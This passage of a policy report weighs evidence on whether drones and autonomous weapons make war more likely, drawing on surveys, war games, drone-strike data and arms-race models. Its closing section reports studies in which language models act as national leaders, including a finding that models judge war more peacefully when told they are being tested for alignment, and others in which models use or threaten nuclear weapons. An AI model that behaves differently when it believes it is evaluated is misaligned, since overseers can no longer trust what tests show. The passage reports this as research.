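| Shoot down the next aircraft after losing one's own | 23% | 64% |

The top right figure is uncertain. CNAS writes that support for sending aircraft "dropped by 10 percent" when they had crews, which would leave about 42%, but support may have dropped *to* 10%. CNAS calls the difference statistically significant, although a 10-point gap between groups of roughly 130 people could easily be chance. It also describes the 27-point gap on shooting down aircraft as "much smaller", which would be wrong if the first gap were only 10 points.

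In the CNAS scenario, people were more willing to risk a drone than a crew. This seems to conflict with Walsh and Schulzke's finding that drones and crewed aircraft were about equally acceptable. The difference in danger to the pilots probably explains this. In Walsh and Schulzke's Yemen stories, the enemy probably couldn't shoot at aircraft, whereas the CNAS crew had an even chance of being shot down. Removing the crew changes little if the crew was already safe. Drones may therefore lower the threshold for using force most against opponents with effective air defences, mainly other states.

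CNAS also surveyed 656 people it calls experts, whom it recruited by email, on the web and through social media. Nearly half had served in the military, and a similar share had worked with drones. The group leaned the same way as the public on all three decisions, although the absence of a crew made less difference to their willingness to send an aircraft. The 102 respondents from outside the United States answered much like the Americans.

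The results differed in a third group, 263 Indians recruited through Mechanical Turk. They were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft, but there was no statistically significant difference between the two in their willingness to shoot down an aircraft or to retaliate. Indians were much more willing than Americans to escalate, even over a lost drone. CNAS suggests that the long dispute with Pakistan over Kashmir has accustomed them to border clashes. If so, restraint over lost drones may be weakest between rivals that already clash often, where it would be most useful.

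None of these samples was representative, and respondents had only a few sentences of information about the crisis. Military experience also seems to matter. Respondents who had served were more likely than those who had not to approve of escalation after the loss of a drone, but service made no difference after the loss of a crewed aircraft. Veterans seem to have cared more than civilians about the hostile act itself, whether or not anybody had died.

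### War games with military professionals

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, had 28 people with military experience debate their decisions in teams, rather than answer a short questionnaire alone. Each of the seven games had one team of three to five people, who acted as a planning cell at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to prepare a response for a senior commander.

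In the scenario, Katunia and Dakastan are neighbours in a territorial dispute, and Dakastan is an American ally. Katunian forces fire a missile at an American reconnaissance plane in Dakastani airspace, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. In four games the plane was an unarmed Predator drone. In the other three, which were otherwise identical, it was an MC-12, a reconnaissance aircraft with similar capabilities, and its crew of four died.

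All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, while none of the four that lost a drone did. The drone teams combined diplomacy with shows of strength. One moved its flights farther from the border and asked for a public condemnation. Another proposed sanctions, fighter escorts and a threat to use force if it happened again. Of the crew teams, two planned to strike Katunian military facilities and the third planned to attack any forces that interfered with recovering the bodies. Two of the three were prepared to send troops into Katunia to bring the bodies back.

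The split is hard to attribute to chance, even with only seven games. If three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes regardless of what they had lost, random assignment would put all three in the crewed-aircraft group only once in 35 times.

The recorded discussions are more useful than the count because they show how the teams reached their decisions. Participants who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still worried, more than Lin-Greenberg had expected, that doing nothing would invite further attacks. Several wanted to deter Katunia but thought an air strike would start a larger conflict. The teams that lost a crew talked about the dead and never mentioned the plane's cost. When one officer proposed waiting before using force, his teammates overruled him because they thought waiting would lead Katunia to conclude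 that it could shoot down Americans.

The games do not show whether the teams were reacting to the presence of a crew or to four deaths. To test this, Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 American military officers, who read a similar scenario and chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited air strike. Some read that the enemy had shot down a drone, and others that it had shot down a crewed aircraft whose pilot was killed, captured or rescued. On average, the officers favoured a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot was rescued. The effect therefore does not require a death, though the officers may have been reacting to how close the pilot came to dying.

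No team played Katunia, so the games can't show whether restraint would have calmed the crisis or encouraged another attack. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could exhaust a state's patience, especially if it has few drones. The value of the machine may matter too. One officer thought losing an extremely sensitive aircraft could justify a raid or strike to deal with the wreckage, and an autonomous weapon may carry software its owner badly wants to keep from an enemy.

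### Easier first use against weaker retaliation

If governments are more willing to send drones but less willing to avenge them, drones could either raise or lower the overall risk of escalation. In another war game, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders might also be more prone to shoot down a rival's drones, because they expect little retaliation. The Americans in the CNAS survey also tended to be more willing to shoot down drones.

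Their answers allow a rough calculation if we treat the share of people who approved of each step as the chance that a government would take it. Once a drone is in the disputed area, the chance that the other side shoots it down and its owner then retaliates is 0.72 × 0.23, or about 17%. For a crewed aircraft, it is 0.45 × 0.64, or about 29%. Each drone flight is therefore less likely to escalate. But if governments sent drones more than about 1.7 times as often as they would have sent crewed aircraft, the total number of escalating incidents would rise.

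The result depends heavily on the uncertain CNAS figure. If 42% of respondents would send crewed aircraft, drones go out about 1.2 times as often and escalating incidents fall by nearly a third. If only 10% would, drones go out about five times as often and the incidents triple. Neither result is a forecast, because shares of survey respondents are not probabilities of government action. The calculation does show that restraint after a drone is lost can't by itself establish that drones make crises safer, because the effect also depends on how many more drones governments send, and cheap drones make it possible to send a great many.

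The restraint also applies only when the sole loss is a machine. If a drone or an autonomous weapon kills the other side's soldiers, their government has deaths to avenge, and it has no obvious reason to hold back just because the attacking weapon had no crew. Lin-Greenberg and CNAS did not test that case.

### Experiments that vary autonomy itself

All of these experiments are about the absence of a crew, except the RAND survey, which asked about robots. Very few researchers have varied a weapon's autonomy while measuring people's willingness to use force, even in 2025 and 2026.

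Recent experiments on autonomous weapons mostly measure attitudes to the weapons rather than willingness to use force when no soldier is at risk. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (2026), which covers the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, found that the risk of misidentifying targets affected support for using the weapons, but the type of enemy did not. This somewhat eases the concern that earlier experiments may have inflated approval by often using terrorists as the enemy. Other researchers ask people to choose between an autonomous weapon and a remotely piloted one for an operation already under way. The answers tell us about attitudes to autonomous killing, but they can't show whether a government with autonomous weapons would start more operations.

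To test whether people are more willing to use force with autonomous weapons than with remotely piloted ones, researchers would have to present participants with the same dispute, vary which of the two weapons is available, and let them choose not to attack. It would also help if something like the weather determined which weapon was available, so that participants didn't read anything into its availability.

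Until someone does this, the drone experiments are the best guide, and they give little reason to expect autonomy to increase public support. Walsh and Schulzke pointed out in their 2015 study that the crew of a remotely piloted drone is already far from the battlefield, so removing the crew protects nobody. This is true of large drones like the Reaper, but less so of short-range drones, whose pilots often work close to the front and are targets themselves, or of ground vehicles that still carry soldiers. Autonomy could even reduce support for an attack, since many people who accept remotely piloted drones are uneasy about machines that decide to kill.

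Critics who worry about autonomy in particular therefore have to base their argument on other mechanisms, such as cheaper, more numerous strikes or decisions made too fast for people to stop. Public opinion surveys are poorly suited to testing either.

### The missing leaders

This research includes almost none of the people who would decide whether to start a war. Lin-Greenberg's teams, which mixed officers with enlisted personnel, knew how the military draws up options for a commander. They are therefore more informative than a random sample of the public, but an elected leader must also consider voters and allies. A president who loses a drone may face a television campaign for revenge, or may welcome an excuse to do nothing.

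In at least one experiment on automation, British members of Parliament read about a crisis in which Russia had invaded Estonia. In some circumstances, they found a threat to launch nuclear weapons automatically more credible than one that left the launch to people. This result bears on the dispute over whether automation makes threats believable, but it doesn't show whether the politicians would have started a war themselves.

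Lin-Greenberg also cites earlier research in which American presidents and national security officials were more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft. Where this evidence comes from real decisions, presidents chose drones for particular missions, so a difference between drone missions and other missions may have little to do with the drones. To address this problem, McDonald and Walsh had the weather determine which weapon was used.

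## What two decades of armed drones show

In late 2002 an American drone killed a senior al-Qaeda leader and five other men in Yemen, the first known drone strike outside a war zone. Presidents and generals have since spent two decades deciding how often to use a weapon that puts none of their own people in danger. Their decisions are the closest thing to a historical test of the threshold claim.

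### American strikes outside declared battlefields

As the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Drone wars* (2017) explains, the London newsroom spent ten years piecing together American strikes from officials, news reports and its own researchers. It recorded 57 strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia under George W. Bush and at least 563 under Barack Obama, according to Airwars, a monitoring group that now hosts the data. These are the figures for Obama's presidency up to the end of 2016:

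| Country | Strikes | People killed | Civilians among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 373 | 2,089–3,406 | 257–634 |
| Yemen | 158–178 | 777–1,075 | 124–161 |
| Somalia | 32–39 | 242–454 | 3–12 |
| Total | 563–590 | 3,108–4,935 | 384–807 |

Drones carried out nearly all of these attacks. New America, a Washington think tank, separately counted 514 strikes in the three countries between 2009 and June 2016, and all but 25 involved drones (Just Security, *New American Foundation (NAF) Data*, 2016).

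The campaigns later moved from Pakistan to Somalia. New America's *Quietly, Pakistan Wages a Deadly Drone Campaign Inside Its Own Borders* (2025) counts 48 American drone strikes in Pakistan under Bush, 353 under Obama, 13 under Donald Trump and none since mid-2018. *Exiting Somalia's war* (Walldorf, 2026) uses New America's data to count 219 strikes in Somalia in Trump's first term, 51 under Joe Biden and 198 in Trump's second term by July 2026. The Somali figures include attacks by crewed aircraft.

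All these counts are probably too low. The American military said it had carried out at least 120 strikes in Yemen in 2017, but New America found specific reports of only 48 operations.

### Whether drones caused the campaigns

Pakistan is the critics' strongest example because the United States conducted its campaign there almost entirely with drones. Sending crewed bombers or commandos would have risked Americans being killed or captured in a partner country. Gartzke and Walsh (2022), in *The drawbacks of drones*, argue that drones encourage the use of force in such places. Because the strikes were secret, Congress, the courts and the press also could not examine them as closely as an ordinary military operation.

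The choice of targets supports the same conclusion. Walsh (2018), in *Is Technology the Answer?*, describes how strikes that were at first limited to leaders of groups attacking the United States spread to low-ranking militants and to groups whose main fight was with the Pakistani authorities. In Yemen, some strikes killed men who were preparing to attack Yemeni troops. Micah Zenko, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that the United States had become the "counterinsurgency air force" of Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. It seems unlikely that a president would have risked a pilot to kill a minor fighter whose quarrel was with Islamabad. The CIA may have moved on to lesser targets because it had already killed much of al-Qaeda's leadership, but it might have stopped there if the strikes had endangered Americans.

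Sceptics can reply that the number of strikes followed the wars on the ground. New America's *The Drones in Pakistan Are Silent* (2018) notes that strikes in Pakistan peaked in 2010, when the United States had about 100,000 soldiers across the border in Afghanistan and was carrying out the strikes partly to protect them. By 2018 it had about 15,000 there, the Pakistani army had driven out many militants, and the strikes had nearly ended, though the drones were as available as ever. In Somalia, American strikes rose from 10 in 2024 to 124 in 2025, according to military figures in Army Times' *US carried out nearly 50 strikes in Somalia so far this year* (2026). No new weapon explains the increase. Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) attributes much of it to American air support for an offensive against Islamic State by the forces of Puntland, a Somali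 region. The Trump administration had also let local commanders authorise strikes that previously needed approval from much higher up.

These swings show that having drones doesn't by itself lead to strikes. But they don't refute the critics, because a lower threshold means more strikes *for a given reason*, and the reasons kept changing.

Raids and drone strikes in Yemen both increased in 2017, according to the Sana'a Center, a Yemeni research institute, probably because a new American administration wanted more military action of every kind. If drones had mainly replaced raids, raids should have become rarer. In Somalia, American special forces and gunships had been fighting for four years before the first drone strike in 2011. The United States also had cruise missiles, which put no pilots at risk, long before it had armed drones. Obama's first strike in Yemen, in December 2009, used cruise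 missiles with cluster munitions and killed 55 members of a tribe whom commanders had mistaken for al-Qaeda. A drone, unlike a cruise missile, can watch a house for hours before anyone decides to fire. Some of the extra strikes may therefore be due to better surveillance rather than crew safety.

Drones probably made most of the campaign in Pakistan possible, since the realistic alternative was often to do nothing. In Yemen and Somalia, they added to campaigns that the United States was also willing to fight by other means. This is fairly good evidence that commanders will strike lesser targets when doing so is safe and easy, but the targets were armed groups, so it doesn't show what would happen in wars between states.

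### When the loss is a machine

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace. Russia denied losing any aircraft and took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet, and a pilot died. This time Russia bombarded Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, bombed a Turkish supply convoy, sent warships with long-range air defences to the Mediterranean and imposed sanctions. In *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) uses these incidents to introduce the theory that drones lead states to use force more often but make each clash less likely to escalate.

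The two incidents are unusually comparable because they involved the same two governments in the same area within weeks. But they differed in two ways at once. Nobody died in the first, and Russia could also pretend that it hadn't happened, which is much harder when a pilot has been killed.

In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz, and neither government hid it. Trump ordered strikes on Iran and cancelled them less than an hour before they were due, according to The Forge, an Australian military education site. The United States instead attacked Iranian radar and missile batteries with cyber weapons. Trump said publicly that killing an estimated 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. The absence of a crew therefore seems to have influenced his decision even though the incident was public,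 but only at the last moment. It may also have influenced Iran, since an Iranian commander said that his forces could have shot down a crewed American aircraft flying nearby and chose not to.

Lin-Greenberg developed the theory into a book, *The Remote Revolution* (2025), which combines the war games with historical case studies. The dissertation behind it examines American reconnaissance flights during the Cold War and Israeli drone operations from the 1960s to the late 2010s. The Soviet Union and China brought down dozens of American military aircraft outside combat zones, some with crews and some without. The United States generally refused to acknowledge the lost drones, even when its rivals paraded the wreckage through their capitals. The book also discusses the U-2 spy plane that the Soviet Union shot down in 1960, capturing its pilot, Gary Powers. *How drones are altering contemporary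 warfare* (Dizikes, 2025) reports that Lin-Greenberg thinks the summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev would very likely have gone ahead if the plane had been a drone.

The Cold War cases support the theory less strongly than the war games, in which every team that lost a crew wanted to strike back. During the Cold War, American governments that lost crews mostly sent strong diplomatic protests. When North Korea shot down a Navy reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing all 31 people on board, President Nixon mobilised a large force but didn't attack. Fifty years later, President Trump came within an hour of bombing Iran over the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. Whether an aircraft has a crew is clearly only one of the things leaders consider, and perhaps not the main one.

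Drone incidents have also escalated. On 10 February 2018 an armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israel, which shot it down and then bombed the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during that raid, and Israel then attacked Syrian air defences and military positions much more widely, until Russia intervened. The Forge calls this uncontrolled escalation and says it began because Iran sent a drone where it would not have risked a crewed aircraft.

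That is a fair objection to any claim that drones keep clashes small, but it does not refute all of Lin-Greenberg's theory. The theory predicts restraint from the side that loses a drone, and Iran, which lost this one, did not start the next round. Israel started it after the intrusion, and launched its widest strikes after losing a crewed jet. Sending a drone can still start a dangerous exchange if the other side sees the flight itself as an attack.

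### Clashes between states since 2025

The Dutch peace group PAX warned in 2018, according to ExecutiveGov, that governments may be readier to send drones than crewed aircraft, and readier to shoot them down. Americans in the CNAS survey showed the same pattern, and events in Europe in 2025 fit it too. Russia frequently flew drones into NATO territory, and NATO countries typically tried to shoot them down. When three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace in September, NATO aircraft intercepted them without firing, and the incident ended with the expulsion of a Russian diplomat. None of these incursions led to a war, but the use of drones doesn't fully explain that, because Russia and the NATO countries had strong reasons to avoid a direct war whatever kind of aircraft was involved.

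India and Pakistan fit the pattern less well. Both countries now use drones constantly along the Line of Control, the military border in Kashmir, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Strategic Use of Drones in Pakistan–India Irregular Warfare*. But their crisis of May 2025 began with air strikes by crewed Indian jets, some of which Pakistan shot down. India turned to drones the next day, 8 May, and Pakistan brought down 77 of them, according to Ali (2025), writing for a Pakistani think tank. India accused Pakistan of launching drones and missiles at Indian cities that day. Each side attacked the other's air bases before a ceasefire on 10 May.

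Drones did not start that crisis, but they let both sides continue it without risking more pilots. In a February 2026 talk summarised by Vercesi (2026) in *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg described drones as new "rungs" on the escalation ladder. A new rung can let a government stop at a limited response, or make the next step up easier. In May 2025, the exchange of drones did not stop either country from going further.

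### Drone strikes and later violence

Researchers have used statistics mostly to study what happens after a strike, which is a different question. Gartzke and Walsh found that, in Pakistan, strikes that killed militants were followed by more terrorist attacks on civilians in cities and no fall in attacks on government targets. Civilian deaths from the strikes had no discernible effect. Gartzke and Walsh think that militants moved to the cities to escape the drones and attacked the easiest targets there, because the ground was unfamiliar and the police and army presence was stronger.

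Drones may strike when violence is already rising, so *The Wane of Command* (Rigterink, 2020) compares the months after a drone killed a terrorist leader with the months after a drone targeted one and missed. Since luck plays a large part in whether a missile hits, groups that lost a leader should otherwise resemble those that didn't. Groups carried out more attacks after a hit than after a miss, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the next six months, when it ranged from 47.7% to 70.3%.

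In contrast, *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* found that the drone programme was associated with nine to thirteen fewer insurgent attacks a month in the area it covered, a fall of roughly half from about 21. Monthly casualties fell by 51 to 86, from about 100. The strikes did too little damage to explain such a drop, and the study attributes much of it to militants changing their behaviour because they expected to be hit.

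These results conflict less than they seem to. A drone programme can suppress violence where the drones fly but push some of it into the cities, and killing a leader can make a group more violent for a few months even if constant surveillance makes the whole area calmer. If Gartzke and Walsh are right, some of the harm from a strike falls on people in Pakistani cities, who have no say in American decisions. The government that orders a strike can then see few drawbacks to it even when the overall harm is considerable.

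Evidence from other countries is thinner. *Do armed drones counter terrorism or are they counterproductive* covers all eighteen countries that had armed drones between 2001 and 2019 and links their drone programmes to significantly less terrorism. Only a few researchers have tested whether drones affect conflict between states. In a master's thesis, *The Small-State Drone Advantage*, Hung (2024) used data on pairs of countries from 2000 to 2020 and found no direct link between small states having combat drones and their involvement in international crises. This is weak evidence against a large effect, but crises are rare and most small states acquired drones late in the period, so the test could easily have missed a moderate one. It also measured involvement in crises, which is different from starting them.

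### Why owners differ from non-owners

In *A global time-series analysis of armed uninhabited aerial vehicle proliferation*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) found that security threats such as terrorism make countries more likely to seek armed drones, and that after 2010 non-democracies became more likely than democracies to seek and obtain them. Governments may buy drones because they expect a war, in which case drone owners would fight more wars than other countries even if the drones had no influence on their decisions.

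The eighteen-country study partly addresses this with two-way fixed effects, a method that compares each country with itself over time and removes changes common to all countries in a given year. This controls for lasting differences between countries, such as a long-disputed border. It can't control for something that changes in one country at the same time as the purchase, such as a new president who buys drones and also doubles the size of the police.

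Most of the evidence also comes from American drone use, which is becoming less typical. According to figures in Lawfare, 40 states were using drones by 2023, up from 16 in 2018. By then, 91 armed groups and other non-state actors had launched drone attacks, up from six. Many of these users have no free press to count their strikes and no voters to punish them for losing soldiers.

People decided on all of these strikes, and officials sometimes held back. John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said in 2012 that the United States had decided against some strikes to avoid injuring civilians. Nobody can tell from these campaigns how many more attacks would have occurred if the drones had chosen their own targets, or whether a government would show the same restraint after a clash that no human on either side had ordered.

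## Arms racing and fast escalation: models, war games and simulations

American drones mostly flew against opponents without drones. There is no well-documented crisis that autonomous weapons escalated by themselves, so the evidence on rival states that both field them comes mostly from models, war games and simulations.

### Why rivals build weapons both would rather do without

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for AI models, describes a defence minister who must either accept verifiable limits on autonomous strike drones or speed up their deployment, while a rival state faces the same choice. The minister would most like to speed up deployment while the rival accepts limits. The next best outcome is for both to accept limits, followed by both speeding up. The worst is to accept limits while the rival speeds up.

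Any numbers in that order will do. Here higher is better, and the first number in each cell is state A's.

| | B limits | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A builds** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B limits its weapons, A gets 5 from building and 3 from limiting. If B builds, A gets 1 from building and 0 from limiting. A therefore does better by building, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They both build and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had limited their weapons. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

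Inspections can change the result. Suppose inspectors have a probability q of catching a state that cheats before its new weapons give it an advantage. If they catch it, the other state builds too, and both get 1. Cheating on a rival that keeps its word is now worth 5(1 − q) + q, or 5 − 4q, while keeping the agreement is worth 3. Once inspectors catch at least half of all cheating, a state no longer gains by cheating on such a rival. But a state that expects its rival to cheat still does better by building, so inspections make an agreement possible but don't guarantee one.

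Rivals also face the same choice every year. Suppose each limits its weapons as long as the other does, and builds permanently after discovering a breach. Let d be the value a government puts on next year's payoff relative to this year's. If discovery takes one year, a state that cheats gets 5 once and 1 in every later year, while a state that complies gets 3 every year, so complying is at least as good if d is at least 0.5. If discovery takes k years, the condition is that dᵏ is at least 0.5. A government that values next year at 80% of this year will therefore keep the agreement if it expects discovery within three years (0.8³ is 0.51), but not if it expects discovery to take four (0.8⁴ is 0.41).

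A state could easily take a long time to discover that a rival has autonomous weapons. Altmann and Sauer (2017) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that autonomy is essentially software, so an autonomous drone and a remotely piloted one may look identical from outside.

The table also assumes that both states are better off if neither builds, which some governments would dispute. A country with few soldiers and a large, hostile neighbour might value "both build" at 4, and it would have no reason to sign. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) notes that in Ukraine, cheap drones and dense sensor coverage have arguably meant ruinous losses for massed armoured assaults. If autonomous weapons mainly help defenders, two rivals that both have them could be safer than two that have none.

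### A simulated race

*Modelling a race for autonomy* (Wilmes, 2023), a master's thesis from the Dutch research institute TNO, simulates a race between two invented nations over 30 years. Nation A is rich and has a strong military, a technological lead and higher ethical standards, which in the model mean it needs more people to operate its machines. Nation B is poorer but grows faster. Each watches the other's stock of autonomous systems and buys more or better ones in response. The model leaves out war, trade, diplomacy and allies. Many of the inputs are estimates, so Wilmes ran the model 5,000 times with values drawn from wide ranges.

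Wilmes counted a run as an arms race if either nation's defence spending rose by more than 50% in five years. About 40% of the runs met that test, and races were more common when both governments reacted quickly to each other's purchases. Nation A finished ahead in half of the runs without a race, but in only 22% of those in which both nations raced. In two-thirds of the races at least one nation spent more than 46% of its GDP on defence, which Wilmes regards as extreme, so these figures are not forecasts.

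Wilmes then capped autonomy at the level where a machine carries out its own suggestions only after a human approves them. The nations could no longer compete by making their systems more autonomous, so they competed by buying more of them. The thesis gives conflicting results, so it is unclear whether the cap prevented many races. Wilmes reports 30% to 40% fewer races in one passage, slightly more races under the strictest cap in another, and no significant reduction in the summary.

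The shift to quantity is a problem for supporters of limits, but a smaller one than it seems. The capped nations would be building up drones that fire only after a human approves, which are not autonomous weapons. That would be expensive, and it could still make attacks cheaper. But it would not create the danger of weapons reacting to each other before anyone can intervene, a danger the model doesn't cover. A treaty meant to stop all arms racing would probably need to limit numbers as well as autonomy.

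In the model, nation A prevented more races by restricting nation B's access to money, components and skilled researchers than by agreeing to a cap. But the model doesn't include diplomacy or war, so B can't respond to such restrictions by breaking off talks or attacking.

### What states are building

Burgess Laird's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (RAND, 2020) judged that the United States and China had by far the best-funded programmes and that Russia lagged behind. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2026 listed autonomy separately for the first time, at $13.4 billion. Most of the money was for uncrewed aircraft, including remotely piloted ones, so the figure overstates spending on autonomous weapons. China publishes its total defence budget but no comparable figure for autonomy, and much of Russia's military budget is secret.

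Total budgets are mixed evidence of a race. China's official defence budget rose by 7.2% in 2025. Five years at that rate would add about 42%, short of the 50% in Wilmes's definition. Russia's military spending has more than doubled since 2021, but Russia has been fighting a war. A race in one type of weapon might also not show up in total budgets, which include salaries and other weapons such as submarines.

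Countries' military programmes show more rivalry. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, and presented it as a response to China's advantage in numbers. China displayed uncrewed combat aircraft and large underwater drones at a parade in September 2025. Russia set up a separate branch of its armed forces for uncrewed systems in 2025, a year after Ukraine did.

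*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* nevertheless warns that "AI arms race" may be the wrong label for what could be ordinary modernisation. The test is whether a state would build less if its rival built less. Replicator suggests that the United States would, at least in part. Ukraine and Russia need drones that can fly through jamming, regardless of what anyone else builds, so a third country's promise of restraint would hardly affect them.

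### How weapons could outrun the people in charge

Altmann and Sauer argue that autonomous weapons would set off an arms race and make crises more dangerous. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and favour a ban. They say the weapons could spread easily because they require only software, which people can copy or steal, and parts that civilian industry already makes, whereas nuclear weapons require rare materials and an enormous state programme. When they wrote, the price of lidar, the laser sensor on many self-driving cars, had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars. They expect that if one leading power deploys autonomous weapons, others will soon follow.

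Once several states have autonomous weapons, speed becomes an advantage. A remotely piloted drone must wait for its pilot's decision to arrive by radio, and an autonomous opponent may shoot it down in the meantime. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal decisions to machines only where events move faster than people can react. But he conceded that a competitor might be more willing to delegate and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete, which is the reasoning in the payoff table.

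Suppose two swarms of autonomous drones face each other at close range during a political crisis, each programmed to respond to an attack within a fraction of a second. One side's software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and fires, and the other side's software fires back. Neither military could have tested this exchange beforehand, because neither has access to the other's weapons. Altmann and Sauer point out that both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War, but that people had time to discover the mistakes because even the faster missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive.

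The last step of the argument is the least certain. A government can program its drones to retreat, or to ask for approval before they return fire. Commanders also have a reason to keep people involved, since fast weapons can destroy friendly forces by mistake. Whether they keep people involved will depend on how much they expect to lose by waiting, which will differ between a patrol at sea and two swarms a few hundred metres apart. The argument also applies only when both sides have such weapons, as Altmann and Sauer accept.

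Commerce provides examples of escalation involving automated systems. In April 2011 two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million on Amazon. On 6 May 2010 automated high-speed trading contributed to a "flash crash" on the New York Stock Exchange, in which share prices collapsed until automatic circuit breakers suspended trading.

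These cases show that programs that work well separately can together produce a result nobody wanted. But a stock exchange can halt all trading at once and cancel some of the worst trades afterwards, whereas nobody can switch off the weapons of two hostile states or undo a death. War would usually unfold more slowly than a market crash, because drones have to fly to their targets and soon run out of ammunition, while trading programs can exchange thousands of orders a second at almost no cost. Officers might have minutes to intervene in a drone battle, though perhaps only seconds if the two forces were already within range.

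Laird describes how a conflict could escalate to nuclear use without any malfunction. In his example, NATO uses autonomous swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad to help expel a Russian invasion force from the Baltic states. Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same networks, so Moscow could take the attack as an attempt to disarm it and use nuclear weapons while it still can. Crewed bombers could cause the same fear, but large numbers of expendable drones might make such a campaign look more likely to succeed. Laird also worries that if one side slowed its attacks to make room for talks, weapons programmed to exploit every opening might attack harder.

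### A war game with "thinking machines"

RAND explored these dangers in a war game published in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. It was set in a future East Asia where China was the dominant power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all sides had AI and autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, the lead author, explained in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the designers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could lead to escalation at machine speed.

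Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation gives a turn-by-turn account of the war game. Japan and the United States held exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched. On the advice of its AI, China then sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The blockade baffled the American side and failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare, sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed anti-submarine aircraft. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a Chinese submarine with its crew aboard. China fired missiles at their fleets, which took casualties and withdrew, and China declared victory.

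RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. Wong said that machines had escalated in ways the humans "didn't expect and couldn't manage", and that the game changed with the first human deaths.

In the Sasakawa account, however, there is little evidence that speed mattered at the turning points. The blockade was more confusing than fast, and Japan and the United States sank the submarine after deciding that China's behaviour had become unacceptable. The sequence fits Lin-Greenberg's research on drones at least as well as it fits an explanation based on speed. China could attack uncrewed ships and aircraft at seemingly low risk, and the conflict became much more violent once people died.

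One game shows that such a sequence is possible, but not how likely it is. Other players might have ignored the AI's advice about the blockade. RAND's summary reports no comparison game with only crewed forces, so it doesn't show whether the same players would have escalated anyway. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a design that can deal with this problem. In early 2023 the think tank ran crisis games as a randomised trial. The players had at least ten years of national security experience and received differing amounts of information about a rival's use of AI, in weapons and in much else.

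### Crises played by language models

Researchers have also run simulations in which large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, act as national leaders. Researchers can repeat these simulations thousands of times, which isn't possible with war games played by generals.

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (September 2026), Chupilkin asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be, as a country's leader, to start a full-scale war. The scenarios varied the chance of success, domestic support, and the expected civilian, military and economic losses. The average rating was about 21, but it fell to about 7 when Chupilkin added one sentence telling the models that this was a test of their alignment with human values. Without that sentence, the chance of success had the most influence on 17 of the models. Adding it reduced that number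 to eight, and civilian deaths had the most influence on the other 12. If a government tells a model that it is being tested, the model could therefore appear more peaceful than it would be when used as an adviser.

How often the models use nuclear weapons varies greatly between studies. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models on crises and other nuclear questions. In the crises, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers but threatened to in roughly 8% to 22%. When given the same crisis five times, a model made the same choice every time in only 43% of cases. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use about three times as often when advising North Korea as when advising the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in strategy. *Don't Want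 Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, got much more violent results from 21 games in which three models led rival nuclear powers. Depending on the model, they used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of their games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. By contrast, the Heritage Foundation (2026) ran a simulated conflict between the United States and China with GPT-5.1, and the United States used nuclear weapons first in only about 5% of runs.

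Some of this variation may come from the rules of the games. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers played by AI. The two sides avoided war, even after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks began only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a list, so they can't say which difference between the studies mattered. Their explanation is still plausible, because Payne's games always ended with a winner, and a player that has to win by a deadline has little reason to compromise.

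The models also differ from one another. In Cobben and colleagues' weapons dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the drones, while Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate. Across all the prisoner's dilemmas in the study, the share of cooperative choices ranged from 2% for Grok to 98% for Claude.

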